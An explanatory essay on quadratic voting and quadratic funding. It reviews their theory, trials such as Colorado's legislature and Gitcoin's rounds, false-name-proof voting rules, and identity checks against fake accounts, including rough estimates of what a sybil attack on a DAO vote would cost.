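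Partners can also cooperate under voice credits by trading votes across questions. Suppose Ann casts five votes for one proposal and one for another, while Bob casts one for the first and five for the second. Each spends 26 credits. If both instead cast three votes for each proposal, the totals stay the same but each spends only 18 credits, leaving eight for more votes. Georgescu and colleagues show that such trades are possible whenever voters' priorities differ in the right way, which they usually do. Two people whose votes on a question would cancel out can also agree not to vote on it and save their credits for other questions. The main defence is a secret ballot in which people cannot prove how they voted.

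### Who would bother to vote

The theorem assumes that everyone votes. Kaplow and Kominers consider a voter with a $10,000 stake and a one-in-a-million chance that one vote changes the result. According to the formula, she should buy 0.005 votes for $0.000025, and her expected gain after paying is also $0.000025. A transaction fee of one cent would be 400 times that gain.

People who vote in large elections must therefore have other reasons, such as a sense of duty, and they are unlikely to spend only a fraction of a cent. They might pay $1 for one vote, 200 times as many votes as the formula recommends. If most people did this, the outcome would be the same as under majority rule. Even a minority could be enough. Kaplow and Kominers imagine a million voters, of whom a quarter buy one vote each and the rest follow the formula. By their rough calculation, the 750,000 who follow the formula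 would cast fewer than 60,000 votes in total, against 250,000 from the others.

Campaigners could then have great influence by changing how much people think is normal to spend. If a religious leader or celebrity persuaded followers to spend $10 instead of $1, each follower would have about 3.2 votes instead of one. The number of votes each side gets would depend on how persuasive its leaders are as well as how much its supporters care.

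Turnout causes a different problem if people vote only when they expect to gain from it. The expected gain from buying the best number of votes is p²B²/4, so the share of people who vote rises with the square of the stake. Those who vote also buy votes in proportion to their stake, so a group's total votes rise with the cube of the stake. Three people who would each gain 3 would then have as many votes as 81 people with a stake of 1, and could be expected to beat 60 people who would each lose 1. Kaplow and Kominers think this matters little in national elections, where most voters don't make that calculation. It may matter more in a DAO that charges a fee to vote and has a turnout of 5 percent.

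Low turnout is not always harmful. In *On the Representativeness of Voter Turnout*, Kaplow and Kominers (2024) find that when people vote for reasons unrelated to their chance of changing the result, the level of turnout does not matter under certain conditions. For example, if those reasons are also unrelated to people's preferences, the voters are a fair sample of everyone. If the reasons are related to preferences, almost any distortion is possible. Majority rule has the same weakness, so this is not a reason to prefer it, but it does make the efficiency theorem a poor guide to how quadratic voting with money would work in a large election.

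Voice credits avoid the problem of tiny payments because people will spend credits they can't use for anything else, but the credits don't give anyone a reason to vote.

### Misjudging the chance of being decisive

Even people who want to follow the formula have to guess p. Someone who overestimates it tenfold will buy ten times as many votes as they should. If these errors are unrelated to people's stakes and to which side they are on, they tend to cancel out when one side has a clear advantage. Overestimates can even help, because ordinary voters then buy more votes, which makes it more expensive for an extremist to overturn the result.

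When the sides are evenly balanced, the errors do lasting damage. Weyl measures the loss on a scale from 0, when every decision is right, to 1, when every decision is wrong. In a large group, it approaches

½ − 1/(2√(1 + σ²)),

where σ is the standard deviation of people's estimates of p, as a fraction of the average estimate. If σ is 0.5, the loss is about 5 percent. Majority rule loses about 10 percent if stakes follow a bell curve, so quadratic voting does better until σ reaches about 0.76. (Weyl gives 57 percent, but that is the variance, the square of the standard deviation.)

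Errors that favour one side are more serious. People may take their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so supporters of the weaker side expect a closer contest than their opponents do and buy more votes. In the examples Weyl worked out, quadratic voting lost at most 5 percent this way, while majority rule usually lost more than 10 percent. In one based on California's 2008 referendum on gay marriage, quadratic voting lost 4 percent and majority rule lost 47 percent. But when preferences were spread symmetrically, only quadratic voting made errors.

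These examples assume that people draw reasonable conclusions from what they know. A false rumour could do more harm. If it convinced the 60 opponents in the first example that p was three times as high as the supporters thought, they would buy three votes each and defeat the proposal by 180 to 120.

A public running count also gives an advantage to people who vote last, because they no longer have to guess how many votes they need. Suppose the proposal is ahead by 120 to 60 just before voting closes. A single opponent would need 61 more votes, which would cost about $3,700, to save $2,000. Two opponents could split the votes and pay about $930 each, less than half of what the proposal would cost each of them. Organisers can remove this advantage by hiding the count until voting closes.

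## What trials of quadratic voting and quadratic funding have shown

The best-documented trials of quadratic voting show whether ordinary voters can handle the quadratic rule and whether their votes reveal how much they care. These trials gave people voice credits instead of asking them to pay, so they do not test the efficiency theorem for money. Quadratic funding, a rule for matching donations, does use real money.

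### A survey with 100 credits

In *Quadratic voting in the wild*, Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues (2017) compared quadratic voting with an ordinary opinion survey. In February 2016 they asked registered American voters from a market-research panel about ten policies, including a ban on abortion and a higher minimum wage. One group of 1,095 people answered on a seven-point Likert scale, from "very strongly against" to "very strongly in favor". Another 1,048 people watched a 90-second video and then divided 100 credits among the ten policies. A third group of 1,055 did both.

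People managed the quadratic ballot without much trouble. About 65 percent of those who received it finished, compared with 68 percent for the Likert survey. They spent 132 seconds voting and rated the experience 7.9 out of 10, compared with 102 seconds and 8.5 for the Likert survey. Some complained that the budget stopped them from saying what they really felt.

People using quadratic voting also revised their votes on about one policy in three, compared with one in twelve on the Likert scale. Quarfoot and colleagues take this as a sign of more careful thought. Running out of credits can't explain most of the revisions, because they made a vote stronger, but some people may just have been using up credits. Surprisingly few gave a policy zero votes, and the researchers suspect that some people bought a vote on a question they had no opinion about because they had a credit left.

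Respondents then ticked the issues on which they wanted information about taking action. People who chose the most favourable Likert answer and people who cast three or more votes in favour both ticked the box 42 percent of the time. Within the second group, people who had cast four or more votes were more likely to tick it than those who had cast three. The Likert scale put all of these people in one category. Ticking a box takes little effort, so this is modest evidence about what they would do.

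Charlotte Cavaillé and her co-authors found a similar advantage in a later experiment. They also tested a simpler method, following each Likert question with one about the issue's personal importance, and found that it too helped to identify people who cared enough to act. Quadratic voting gave the most consistent improvement, but a group that only wants to know what its members care about could start with the follow-up questions.

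*I Can Show What I Really Like* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2021) also compared quadratic voting with a Likert scale, and Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022) followed up by changing one part of quadratic voting at a time. Neither the version with a budget but a constant price per vote nor the version with a quadratic price but no budget did significantly better than a Likert scale. These preliminary results suggest that both the budget and the quadratic price matter, although failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding one.

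### Four California propositions

In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez (2017) came closer than a survey can to showing whether quadratic voting would change a decision. In May 2016, they asked 647 Californians to vote online on four measures that campaigners were preparing for the state ballot. The measures concerned bilingual teaching, immigration checks, teachers' tenure and public votes on large bond issues. Everyone first voted in the usual way and divided 100 points among the measures to show how important each one was to them.

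About half of the participants then used a simplified quadratic ballot. They could cast four votes with a weight of 1, three with a weight of 1.2, two with a weight of 1.5 or a single vote with a weight of 2. These weights are close to the 1, 1.15, 1.41 or 2 votes per measure that a budget of four credits would buy. The other participants used "storable votes", in which they kept their four ordinary votes and added one bonus vote to the measure of their choice. The researchers promised $250 to an organisation working for any measure that passed.

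Both methods gave the same four results as majority rule. The result on the immigration measure came closest to changing. It failed 136 to 130 under majority rule and 124.6 to 124.4 under quadratic voting. Because one election is weak evidence, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 simulated electorates from the participants' answers. In about 30 percent of them, quadratic voting let a minority win at least one measure.

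They scored each method on a scale where 0 percent meant deciding by coin toss and 100 percent meant always choosing the side with more points. Quadratic voting averaged 98 percent and majority rule 94, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the simulation used people's actual ballots, total welfare fell in 36 percent of the electorates where a minority won at least once. One reason may be that 40 percent of participants chose the single heavy vote, though their own points justified it for only 24 percent.

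In simulations that combined both groups, quadratic voting averaged 97 percent, storable votes 94 and majority rule 89. These differences were not significant either, but they suggest that storable votes, which add one bonus vote and require no arithmetic, might bring more than half of quadratic voting's gain over majority rule. Like voice credits, the 100 points can't measure whether one person cared more than another about the measures as a whole.

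### Colorado's legislators

In spring 2019, the Colorado legislature had about $40 million for more than 100 bills that would together cost over $120 million, according to The Colorado Sun (2019). The year before, Representative Chris Hansen had given each House Democrat 15 votes to cast for 15 different bills, which produced a "big blob" of bills with roughly equal support. This time he tried quadratic voting. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *A New Way of Voting That Makes Zealotry Expensive*, 41 Democrats received 100 credits each to spend on 107 bills.

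Nobody spent all 100 credits on one bill, and many members spread their votes widely because the first vote for any bill cost only one credit. A bill on equal pay for women won by a clear margin. Hansen said some colleagues had to remind themselves what a square was, but a computer program did most of the arithmetic.

Democrats in the state Senate, worried about glitches in the new software, ranked their favourite bills instead. Senator Rachel Zenzinger, who oversaw that process, thought ranking led to a similar outcome more simply. The two lists can't be compared fairly, because House members mostly chose bills from their own chamber.

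Party leaders still had a large say in which bills received money, and they funded some that had received few votes. A plan for a referendum on sports betting, one of the most important proposals of the session, scored low. Hansen believed his colleagues had saved their credits because they knew it would go ahead anyway. If so, a bill can get a low total either because legislators don't care about it or because they expect it to pass.

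Quadratic voting spread in Colorado for a while. RadicalxChange's *Direct Democracy in the Quadratic Rockies* reports that the Colorado Department of Higher Education used it for budget decisions in 2020, and that Democrats from both chambers of the legislature used it in April 2021. RadicalxChange, a foundation that promotes quadratic voting, supplied the software for the 2021 vote.

In July 2023 a conservative think tank sued to stop Democratic legislators in Colorado from using quadratic voting, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado conservatives sue to block 'quadratic voting' by legislative Democrats* (2023). RadicalxChange had been collecting the ballots, sending the legislators only the totals and destroying the individual records. Denver District Court's *Order re Determination of Questions of Law* (2024) held that this broke the state's open meetings law, which forbids secret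 ballots. The judge called quadratic voting useful and lawful, and banned only its use without full transparency. The Democrats still replaced it in April 2024, according to Goodland's *The votes are in and here's what Colorado lawmakers want to spend*.

The ruling is a problem for any public body that wants to use the method. Secrecy makes it harder for members to trade votes, but the judge held that the public had a right to know how its representatives voted, partly because their rankings could reveal such trades.

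### LessWrong's 75 posts

LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning, planned a quadratic vote to choose the best posts of 2018 for a book. Under the plan in *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review*, about 500 established users would each have 500 points and two weeks to vote for or against 75 posts. The first vote on a post would use one point, the second two, the third three and so on. Casting v votes on a post would therefore use v(v + 1)/2 points, roughly half of v squared, and 500 points would allow at most 31 votes on one post.

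The organiser who wrote the plan thought 20 minutes would be enough to vote on all 75 posts. A colleague who tried it needed about two hours of "heavy work" and feared most people would find the system too complicated. Quarfoot's respondents spent about 13 seconds on each policy, which would come to 16 minutes for 75 items. But they were giving opinions on familiar political issues and did not have to remember and compare long essays.

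One commenter who went through the list wanted only four categories, from "no" to "crucial". Another suggested letting people rate posts on an ordinary scale. The software could then convert the ratings into a quadratic ballot with the same total influence, and voters who wanted more precision could adjust the result.

Another objection arose because only about 25 posts would fit in the book. Once a post has enough votes to be sure of a place, more votes for it are useless, so its supporters have reason to spend their points on other posts. If too many do, it drops out. The sports betting bill in Colorado got few votes, possibly for the same reason, but party leaders there could correct the result.

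### Quadratic funding

Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl introduced quadratic funding in 2019 as a way to pay for public goods such as open-source software, which many people use and few pay for. Donors give their own money, and a sponsor adds matching funds. If the donors give c<sub>1</sub>, c<sub>2</sub> and so on up to c<sub>n</sub>, the project receives a total of

F = (√c<sub>1</sub> + √c<sub>2</sub> + … + √c<sub>n</sub>)².

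Ten people who give $1 each bring the project $100, of which $90 is matching money. One person who gives $10 brings only $10. But if that person gives $1 from each of ten accounts, the project again receives $100. Splitting the gift therefore multiplies the project's funding by ten, whereas using ten accounts in a square-root vote would multiply a person's votes by only about 3.2.

Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) explain the reasoning behind the formula in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*. If S is the sum of the square roots, a small increase in person i's donation, c<sub>i</sub>, raises the project's funding by S/√c<sub>i</sub> for each extra dollar, or $10 in the example. A selfish donor therefore keeps giving until $10 of extra funding is worth $1 to him, or 10 cents for each dollar of funding. When all ten donors have reached that point, another dollar of funding is worth $1 to them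 together, which is what it costs. Without matching, each donor would stop much earlier, when a dollar of funding was worth $1 to him alone.

Wealth still counts, because someone who gives 100 times as much as another donor adds ten times as much to the sum. When everyone in a group gives more, their project's funding rises in proportion. If 100 people give $1 each, their project receives $10,000, and if 100 richer people give $100 each, theirs receives $1 million.

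### Gitcoin's funding rounds

Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and other public goods, is the main test of quadratic funding. By 2025 its grants programme had distributed more than $60 million, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ethereum focused Open-Source Funding Platform Gitcoin to Close Primary Software Dev Unit*. Foundations and companies supply a fixed pool for each round, usually $50,000 to $200,000, and the organisers vet the projects by hand. The software calculates each project's matching funds and scales them to add up to the pool. Most rounds also cap the share that one project can take.

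Suppose the pool is $100,000 and the unscaled matching for all honest projects comes to $1 million. If a cheat gives his own project $1 from each of 1,000 accounts, its unscaled matching is $999,000. The project would receive almost half the pool, and he would get his $1,000 back. Capping each project at 10 percent of the pool would limit him to $10,000 per project.

Gitcoin's main defence was Passport, an identity check. According to *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024), users had to link social media accounts and pay some tokens. Miller and colleagues do not report what share of accounts Gitcoin judged suspect, so readers cannot use their study to separate fake support from real popularity.

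Checking identities does not prevent deals between real people. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) examines a programme run by the blockchain network Optimism, in which a fixed list of voters rewards completed projects. Suppose two voters under quadratic voting have T credits each and favour different projects. Acting alone, each can give their favourite √T votes. If both split their credits equally between the two projects, each project gets 2√(T/2) = √2 × √T votes, or 41 percent more.

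Sympathy between donors can have the same effect without any deal. Suppose one project would help Ann and Bob, another would help only Carol, and each person would benefit equally. If Ann and Bob give $1 each, their project's unscaled matching is $2. If Carol and 100 friends who don't need her project give $1 each, its unscaled matching is $10,100. Carol's project takes nearly the whole pool, although the other would do twice as much good.

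Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who had managed Gitcoin rounds, and six of them complained that quadratic funding favoured the most popular projects. One said that some teams were better at marketing than at building things. Another replied that a noisy project can do well once or twice but loses support if it doesn't deliver.

### Formulas that discount similar donors

Quadratic funding calculates a project's match by adding 2√(c<sub>i</sub>c<sub>j</sub>) for each pair of donors, where c<sub>i</sub> and c<sub>j</sub> are their donations. Ten donations of $1 make 45 pairs at $2 each, for a match of $90. Organizers can therefore reduce the match for pairs of donors who often support the same projects.

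Buterin's version, pairwise quadratic funding, multiplies each pair's matching by

M/(M + s<sub>ij</sub>),

where s<sub>ij</sub> is the sum of √(c<sub>i</sub>c<sub>j</sub>) over all the projects that the two people support, and the organiser chooses M. If M is $10, two people whose only shared project received $1 from each keep 91 percent of their matching. Two who gave $10 each to the same nine projects keep 10 percent. No pair can attract more than 2M, or $20 here, across all projects. But 1,000 accounts form 499,500 pairs, so this limit does little against someone with that many. It also penalises friends who sincerely agree. A commenter on LessWrong's plan liked the way such a rule rewards people for finding neglected causes, but pointed out that nobody could easily tell what their own vote would be worth.

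Gitcoin introduced another formula, connection-oriented quadratic funding, in late 2023, which compares groups of donors instead of individuals. The first version took an extra square root of a donation when the donor had ties to the other group in the comparison. Donors overlapped so much that this happened to almost every donation, and all projects ended up with similar amounts. Gitcoin also tried grouping donors by the exact set of projects they supported, but a cheater could make their accounts look unconnected by adding tiny donations to a different set of projects from each one.

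In the final version, everyone who gives to a project belongs to that project's group, with a weight equal to the share of their donations that went to it. To calculate the matching for project A, the software compares every pair of groups, ignoring people who belong to both. It adds up each group's weighted donations to A, multiplies the two sums and takes the square root, so a pair adds nothing if only one group's remaining members gave to A. The unscaled matching is twice the sum of these square roots over all pairs.

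The table applies this to ten people who give $1 each to project A.

| What else the ten donors do | Quadratic funding | Connection-oriented version |
|---|---|---|
| Give nothing else | $90 | $0 |
| All give $1 to B | $90 | $0 |
| Five give $1 to B, the other five give $1 to C | $90 | $5 |
| Each gives $1 to a different project | $90 | $45 |

These amounts are scaled, so only their size relative to other projects' amounts matters. A cheat with ten accounts can no longer get matching by giving only to his own project. To reach $45, he would have to give as much to ten other projects as to his own. But honest donors lose matching too. Ten strangers who each support only A bring it no matching, and the same is true of ten who independently decide that A and B are the best projects. One of the round managers said that this had happened and that the formula punished people for agreeing.

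All eight managers still thought the new formula distributed money better, though four worried that it gave people less reason to take part, since a donation no longer guaranteed any matching. Of the 38 rounds after its introduction, 32 used it or a blend of the old and new formulas, and these gave out about $4 million of the $4.5 million total. Miller and colleagues interviewed no donors or recipients, and one of the three researchers worked part-time for Gitcoin during part of the project. Their simulations also favoured the new formula, but they modelled 25 donors and one project with unlimited matching money, whereas Gitcoin's projects compete for a fixed pool.

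### Gitcoin in 2026

Gitcoin closed its software unit, Grants Lab, at the end of May 2025. It said in its announcement that the unit had been spending more than it earned for some time. The grants programme continued, and a later Gitcoin budget proposal describes a smaller organisation, again led by co-founder Kevin Owocki.

A proposal for 2026 on Gitcoin's forum would replace the grants programme's one or two large rounds a year with a yearlong campaign on a single theme, divided into monthly campaigns. Continuing to fund projects of every kind could be "a drift toward irrelevance", according to the proposal. These changes provide little evidence about the matching formula. In *Composting Gitcoin 2.0*, Gitcoin blames the closure or sale of many of its businesses on years without profit and a weak market.

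### When more is at stake

People can clearly use a quadratic ballot if it is short and software does the arithmetic. The surveys give fair evidence that people who cast more votes on an issue care more about it. The evidence that quadratic voting leads groups to better decisions is much weaker, since the only trial covered here that measured this found no significant advantage over majority rule.

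None of the voting trials gave anyone much reason to cheat. Survey respondents had nothing to gain from the result, and the Californians were voting on donations of $250. *Quadratic Voting in New York City*, RadicalxChange's account of a pilot in Harlem, lists among its results a $1,000 proposal that received 136 votes. Colorado's legislators had $40 million to divide, but party leaders could override the result, and none of the 41 members could pose as more than one person.

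A vote over a DAO's treasury usually has neither safeguard. Bennett and colleagues calculated how little an attack on such a vote would cost under square-root weighting, but they did not observe one. Gitcoin comes closest to a real test because its rounds offered money to strangers, and its organisers added identity checks, caps and a new formula. A proper test of quadratic voting at high stakes would need a binding decision that someone would gain from manipulating, voters with verified identities, and a comparable group deciding by majority rule.

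## Making sure that one person has one account

Any vote that counts people instead of coins needs a way to limit each person to one account, as does any quadratic vote with enough at stake to make cheating worthwhile. These checks cost money and intrude on privacy, so some groups would prefer a voting rule that gives nobody a reason to open extra accounts.

### Voting when nobody checks

A voting rule is false-name-proof if no one ever gains by voting from more than one account. Majority rule isn't false-name-proof, because a person on the losing side can always open enough accounts to win. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) describes a rule that is false-name-proof. If all the votes are for the same option, that option wins; otherwise, a coin toss decides.

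Suppose a voter wants a proposal to pass. If nobody opposes it, her single vote is enough. If everyone else opposes it, her vote forces a coin toss, and a second vote would add nothing. If the others disagree with each other, the coin toss happens whatever she does. The rule leaves her no reason to cheat, but the result depends very little on what the voters want. In the community of 100, the large holder's payment to himself would pass half the time even if the other 99 members opposed it.

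No rule that treats the options alike can do much better. Conitzer proved in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2007) that if such a rule is false-name-proof and never makes people worse off for voting, it must work as follows. With some fixed probability, it picks an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and picks the one that every voter prefers, or tosses a coin if they disagree. With ten options, even one that all the voters rank first wins at most 20 percent of the time, because that is its chance of being in the pair.

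A group could instead favour one option, for example by passing a proposal only if nobody objects. Extra accounts are then useless, since one objection blocks a proposal no matter how many accounts support it. But on an open network, anyone with a wallet could block every proposal. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) cites a related result for groups that accept or reject several items. Under certain conditions, the only false-name-proof rules that treat the items alike either accept an item if at least one voter wants it or accept it only if every voter does.

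### Charging for extra accounts

These results assume that extra accounts are free. Wagman and Conitzer, in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, let each voter cast one vote for free and charge for every additional one. If c is the price of an extra vote as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter, the best false-name-proof rule for two options gives the leading option a winning chance of

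½ + c × (its lead in votes),

up to a maximum of 1. (An option with no opposing votes always wins.) One more vote raises the chance of winning by at most c, so it is never worth more than it costs. If c is 0.15, an option that leads by 3 votes to 2 wins 65 percent of the time, and one that leads by 5 to 2 wins 95 percent of the time.

Suppose an extra account costs one coin in the community of 100, where the large holder wants a payment worth 100 coins to him. Under majority rule with one vote per account, he could buy 99 accounts, win by 100 to 99 and profit by one coin. Under Wagman and Conitzer's rule, c is 0.01, so the same 99 accounts would give him a 51 percent chance of winning. That chance is worth 51 coins, so he would expect to lose 48.

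Chance affects the result only when the lead is smaller than 1/(2c). In a large electorate the lead is rarely that small, so the majority's choice almost always wins. However, c has to reflect the stake of whoever cares most. If an extra account cost a tenth of a cent and one voter stood to gain $100, an option would need a lead of 50,000 votes to be certain of winning.

The rule also fails when people share the cost of extra accounts. Ten people who want the same outcome can split the price of an account, and all of them benefit from its vote. Wagman and Conitzer worked out the best rule that resists such groups, but it is much less responsive. If c is 0.1 and each side has between a third and two-thirds of the support, the less popular option wins at least 40 percent of the time in a very large electorate.

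To do better, a group has to make extra accounts expensive or check who owns them. It may not need to check everyone. *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* (Conitzer, 2007) describes a protocol in which the organisers look at the votes, check whether the accounts in certain subsets belong to different people, and discard some of the votes if they don't.

### Puzzles that machines can solve

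The traditional way to make accounts harder to create was a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Conitzer and Yokoo pointed out in 2010 that a CAPTCHA doesn't stop one person from registering several times by hand. According to Porcelli's *Clear Human Web* (2026), people were by then already solving CAPTCHAs for others for as little as $1 per thousand.

Software can now pass online tests of humanity without human help. Porcelli cites a program that passes every challenge in one widely used CAPTCHA system with no more attempts than a person needs. He also cites an experiment in which judges talked to a person and an AI model at the same time and mistook the model for the human in 73 percent of cases, so a text interview is also a poor way to screen members. None of this evidence concerns an actual vote, but it suggests that an online test of humanity adds little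 to the price of an account.

### Government documents

The simplest document check is to ask for a photograph of a passport or driving licence, but this has become easy to fool. *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026) profiles the creator of OnlyFake, a site that let anyone produce realistic fake IDs with AI. *Web fraud enters a new age* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in September 2026 that criminals were selling complete synthetic identities that could pass financial firms' identity checks for as little as $200.

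Photographs also put honest members at risk, because the company that checks the photographs may keep them. McConvey (2026), in *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web*, reports a breach allegedly traced to the firm IDScan.net.

A digital document with a government's cryptographic signature is much harder to forge. The holder can use a zero-knowledge proof to prove a fact about the document without showing it. The holder's phone computes a proof that the document has a valid signature, and the voting software checks the proof against the government's public key. To stop people from voting twice, the phone also derives a code from the document and the name of the vote. The same document always gives the same code within one vote, so the software can reject a second ballot. The code changes in the next vote, so nobody can track a person from vote to vote.

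The European Union is building much of what this requires. Every member state must offer residents a free digital identity wallet by the end of December 2026, containing identity data unique within that state. Porcelli reports that phones can produce a suitable zero-knowledge proof in less than a second, though the published version reveals at least one piece of personal information.

The missing part is the code that limits each person to one vote. EU wallets must be able to create a separate pseudonym for each service, but under the current design a user can hold several pseudonyms at one service, or delete one and get another. A DAO that relied on them could therefore count the same person more than once. The standard wallet presentation doesn't solve this either. It lets a service recognise a document it has seen before, but the wallet may present a fresh copy each time, and different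 services can combine their records to link a person's activities.

From 24 December 2026, an organisation that asks EU wallets for data directly must also register with the authorities. Porcelli proposes that one registered issuer check each wallet and hand out anonymous tokens for use elsewhere. The issuer would learn only that someone with a valid document had obtained tokens, not who they were or where they used them. A government that ran the issuer could work out who had obtained tokens, but not where they used them. However, every site would have to trust the issuer, because a dishonest one could give tokens to machines.

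Any system of this kind leaves out people whose governments don't issue a suitable document. A government can also exclude someone by revoking the document, or create extra voters by issuing documents in the names of people who don't exist.

### Iris scans

World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman and formerly called Worldcoin, doesn't depend on governments. According to Citation Needed's *Worldcoin*, a person installs the project's app, finds one of its scanning devices, called Orbs, and receives a World ID after the scan. Torpey (2026) writes in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* that the Orb photographs the person's face and irises to confirm that they are a human who has not enrolled before.

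According to *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024), World by default stores a numerical code computed from a person's iris and does not keep the image. A site that accepts World IDs receives only a zero-knowledge proof and a code specific to that use. But if the data leaks, people cannot replace their irises as they could a password.

World says it has verified about 18 million people, roughly one in 450 worldwide. Its app was available in more than 150 countries by October 2026, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) notes that people must still visit an Orb to prove they are human. That excludes anyone who lives far from one or objects to the scan. Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* lists nine places, including Brazil, Germany and Kenya, that have investigated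 the project or banned it in some form.

One way to cheat is to fool the Orb. World's white paper, which Ohlhaver and colleagues quote, says that it "may get spoofed or compromised by determined actors". Buying a genuine ID is easier. In May 2023, The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* reported that credentials were selling for as little as $30 and that the project had announced countermeasures. According to Gizmodo, buyers in China were getting them from people in Cambodia, Kenya and elsewhere, and the company said that verified World IDs were being sold, not iris scans. Three years later, a blockchain investigator known as ZachXBT alleged that a black market in verified accounts had undermined the project's purpose, according to EtherWorld's *Worldcoin Faces Fresh Backlash as ZachXBT Exposes Project*.

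### Vouching

In a vouching system, existing members confirm that a newcomer is a real person they know. BrightID, a nonprofit, bases its checks on these connections, and Envisioning's *proof of personhood* says that it charges no fee and asks for no personal data. However, its network contains information about who knows whom. In Duniter, software for cryptocurrencies that pay every member a basic income, each vouch is called a certification. Someone who created a fake member would collect a second income, so *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies* (2025) calls it essential that each account belong to exactly one person.

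Counting vouches is not enough to keep out fake accounts. Suppose a newcomer needs five vouches and each member can give ten. Five dishonest members could use their 50 vouches to admit ten fake accounts. Those ten could give 100 vouches and admit 20 more, which could then admit 40, and so on without limit.

Designers therefore also look at the shape of the network. Fake accounts can vouch for one another, but Conitzer and Yokoo explain that it is hard to get honest members to vouch for fakes. A large group of fakes usually has few links to everyone else, and the software can limit how many accounts it accepts through those links. Duniter combines rules about the network's shape with time constraints that slow attackers down. These defences are better at catching thousands of fakes than two or three, and a few may be enough to change the result of a close vote.

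Vouching excludes people who don't know any members. A genuine community with few links to the rest of the network can also look like a group of fake accounts. Some systems have people meet in person instead, which excludes anyone who can't attend. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) describes both approaches and notes that proof-of-personhood systems are not yet used on a large scale.

### Collections of online credentials

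Gitcoin's Passport, now called Human Passport, combines weaker kinds of evidence. Users link an account to outside credentials, which according to *TwoStepDemocracy* can include activity on ordinary websites and blockchains, biometrics and vouches from other people. An organiser decides how much evidence is enough. People can qualify in several ways, but someone with little online history may still fail, and linking credentials can connect a person's wallet to other information about them.

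Many of these credentials show only that someone has an account elsewhere, and one person can have several such accounts. Porcelli reports Meta's estimate that about 10 percent of its monthly active users are duplicate accounts and another 4 percent are false. He adds that such evidence is no harder for an attacker to get than for an honest user. Bennett and colleagues warn that people can farm credentials by building up qualified accounts in advance, and that an attacker may be able to buy these accounts for far less than a DAO's treasury is worth.

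### Real people with rented accounts

Even a perfect check at enrolment can't show who controls the account on the day of the vote. This quickly became a problem for Idena, a blockchain launched in 2019 to give each person one vote and one income. Ohlhaver and colleagues, who include Idena's founder, describe what happened there up to May 2022.

Every one to three weeks, all of Idena's members had to solve six picture puzzles at the same time, within two minutes. Because the puzzles were simultaneous, hardly anyone could keep more than one account, and keeping three was very rare. Bots did not manage to create fake accounts while this system was in use, but that was before today's AI models existed.

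Idena also tried to stop people from selling accounts. It locked 20 percent of each member's earnings, and withdrawing that money destroyed the account. A seller could therefore take a buyer's payment and then withdraw the locked money, leaving the buyer without an account.

Operators got around Idena's limit of one account per person by paying participants in local currency to solve the puzzles at each session, while the operators kept the private keys. Some participants used modified software that hid the keys from them. One operator in Russia claimed to have found more than 500 people, and another in Indonesia had over 1,400 paid accounts. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least 40 percent of Idena's accounts, and three of them controlled about 19 percent.

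Some of these pools may have been voluntary, since running the software was a nuisance and a member could reasonably let someone else do it for a share of the earnings. The payments on the blockchain would look the same either way. But with one vote per account, the 23 entities would have had about 40 percent of the votes whether or not the members understood what they had given up.

Limiting each person to one account still helps, because a person can't sell their only vote and also keep it. The number of votes for sale then can't exceed the number of real people willing to sell. However, checking that each person has only one account can't detect a member who keeps their key and takes a bribe to vote a certain way. It also can't show whether the member or their AI agent cast the vote.

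### Comparing the price of an identity with the prize

*The economic security of Proof of Personhood services* proposes judging a check by what each additional accepted account costs an attacker. Ideally, a person's first account would be free and a second impossible to get at any price. In practice, the first few extra accounts may cost nothing, because friends or relatives will lend theirs.

An account check works only while getting one more account accepted costs more than that account's votes are worth. If an attacker needs n extra accounts to win a prize of G, each account is worth G/n on average. If every account costs the same, the attack is profitable when that cost is below G/n.

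Suppose 5,000 people, with one vote each, vote on whether to send $1 million from a treasury to the attacker. If all 5,000 are opposed, he needs 5,000 extra accounts besides his own, so each is worth $200 to him. If the vote stands at 3,000 to 2,000 against him, he needs only 1,001, and each is worth about $1,000. The table shows what these accounts would cost at three reported prices. The Idena costs are based on paying each member the median reward for one session, $14, although operators probably paid less.

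| Identity | Price | 1,001 accounts | 5,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idena account, rented for one session | $14 | $14,014 | $70,000 |
| World ID, lowest reported price in 2023 | $30 | $30,030 | $150,000 |
| Synthetic identity, lowest reported price in 2026 | $200 | $200,200 | $1,000,000 |

The attack makes a profit in every case except the last, where it breaks even. These are minimum prices, and anyone buying thousands of accounts would probably have to pay more and be easier to notice. Even so, the price of a World ID would have to rise more than sixfold to protect the treasury from an attacker whom everyone opposed, and more than thirtyfold in the closer vote. The designer should therefore apply the test to the narrowest likely margin, especially if the running count is public.

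In Bennett and colleagues' formula for square-root voting, the attacker's budget rises with the square root of the cost per wallet. If each wallet at Uniswap needed a $30 credential on top of the 28 cents in fees, the attacker would need about 12,900 credentials, and the cost of an attack would rise about tenfold, from $74,900 to about $780,000. That is still far below the $302.6 million needed under one vote per token.

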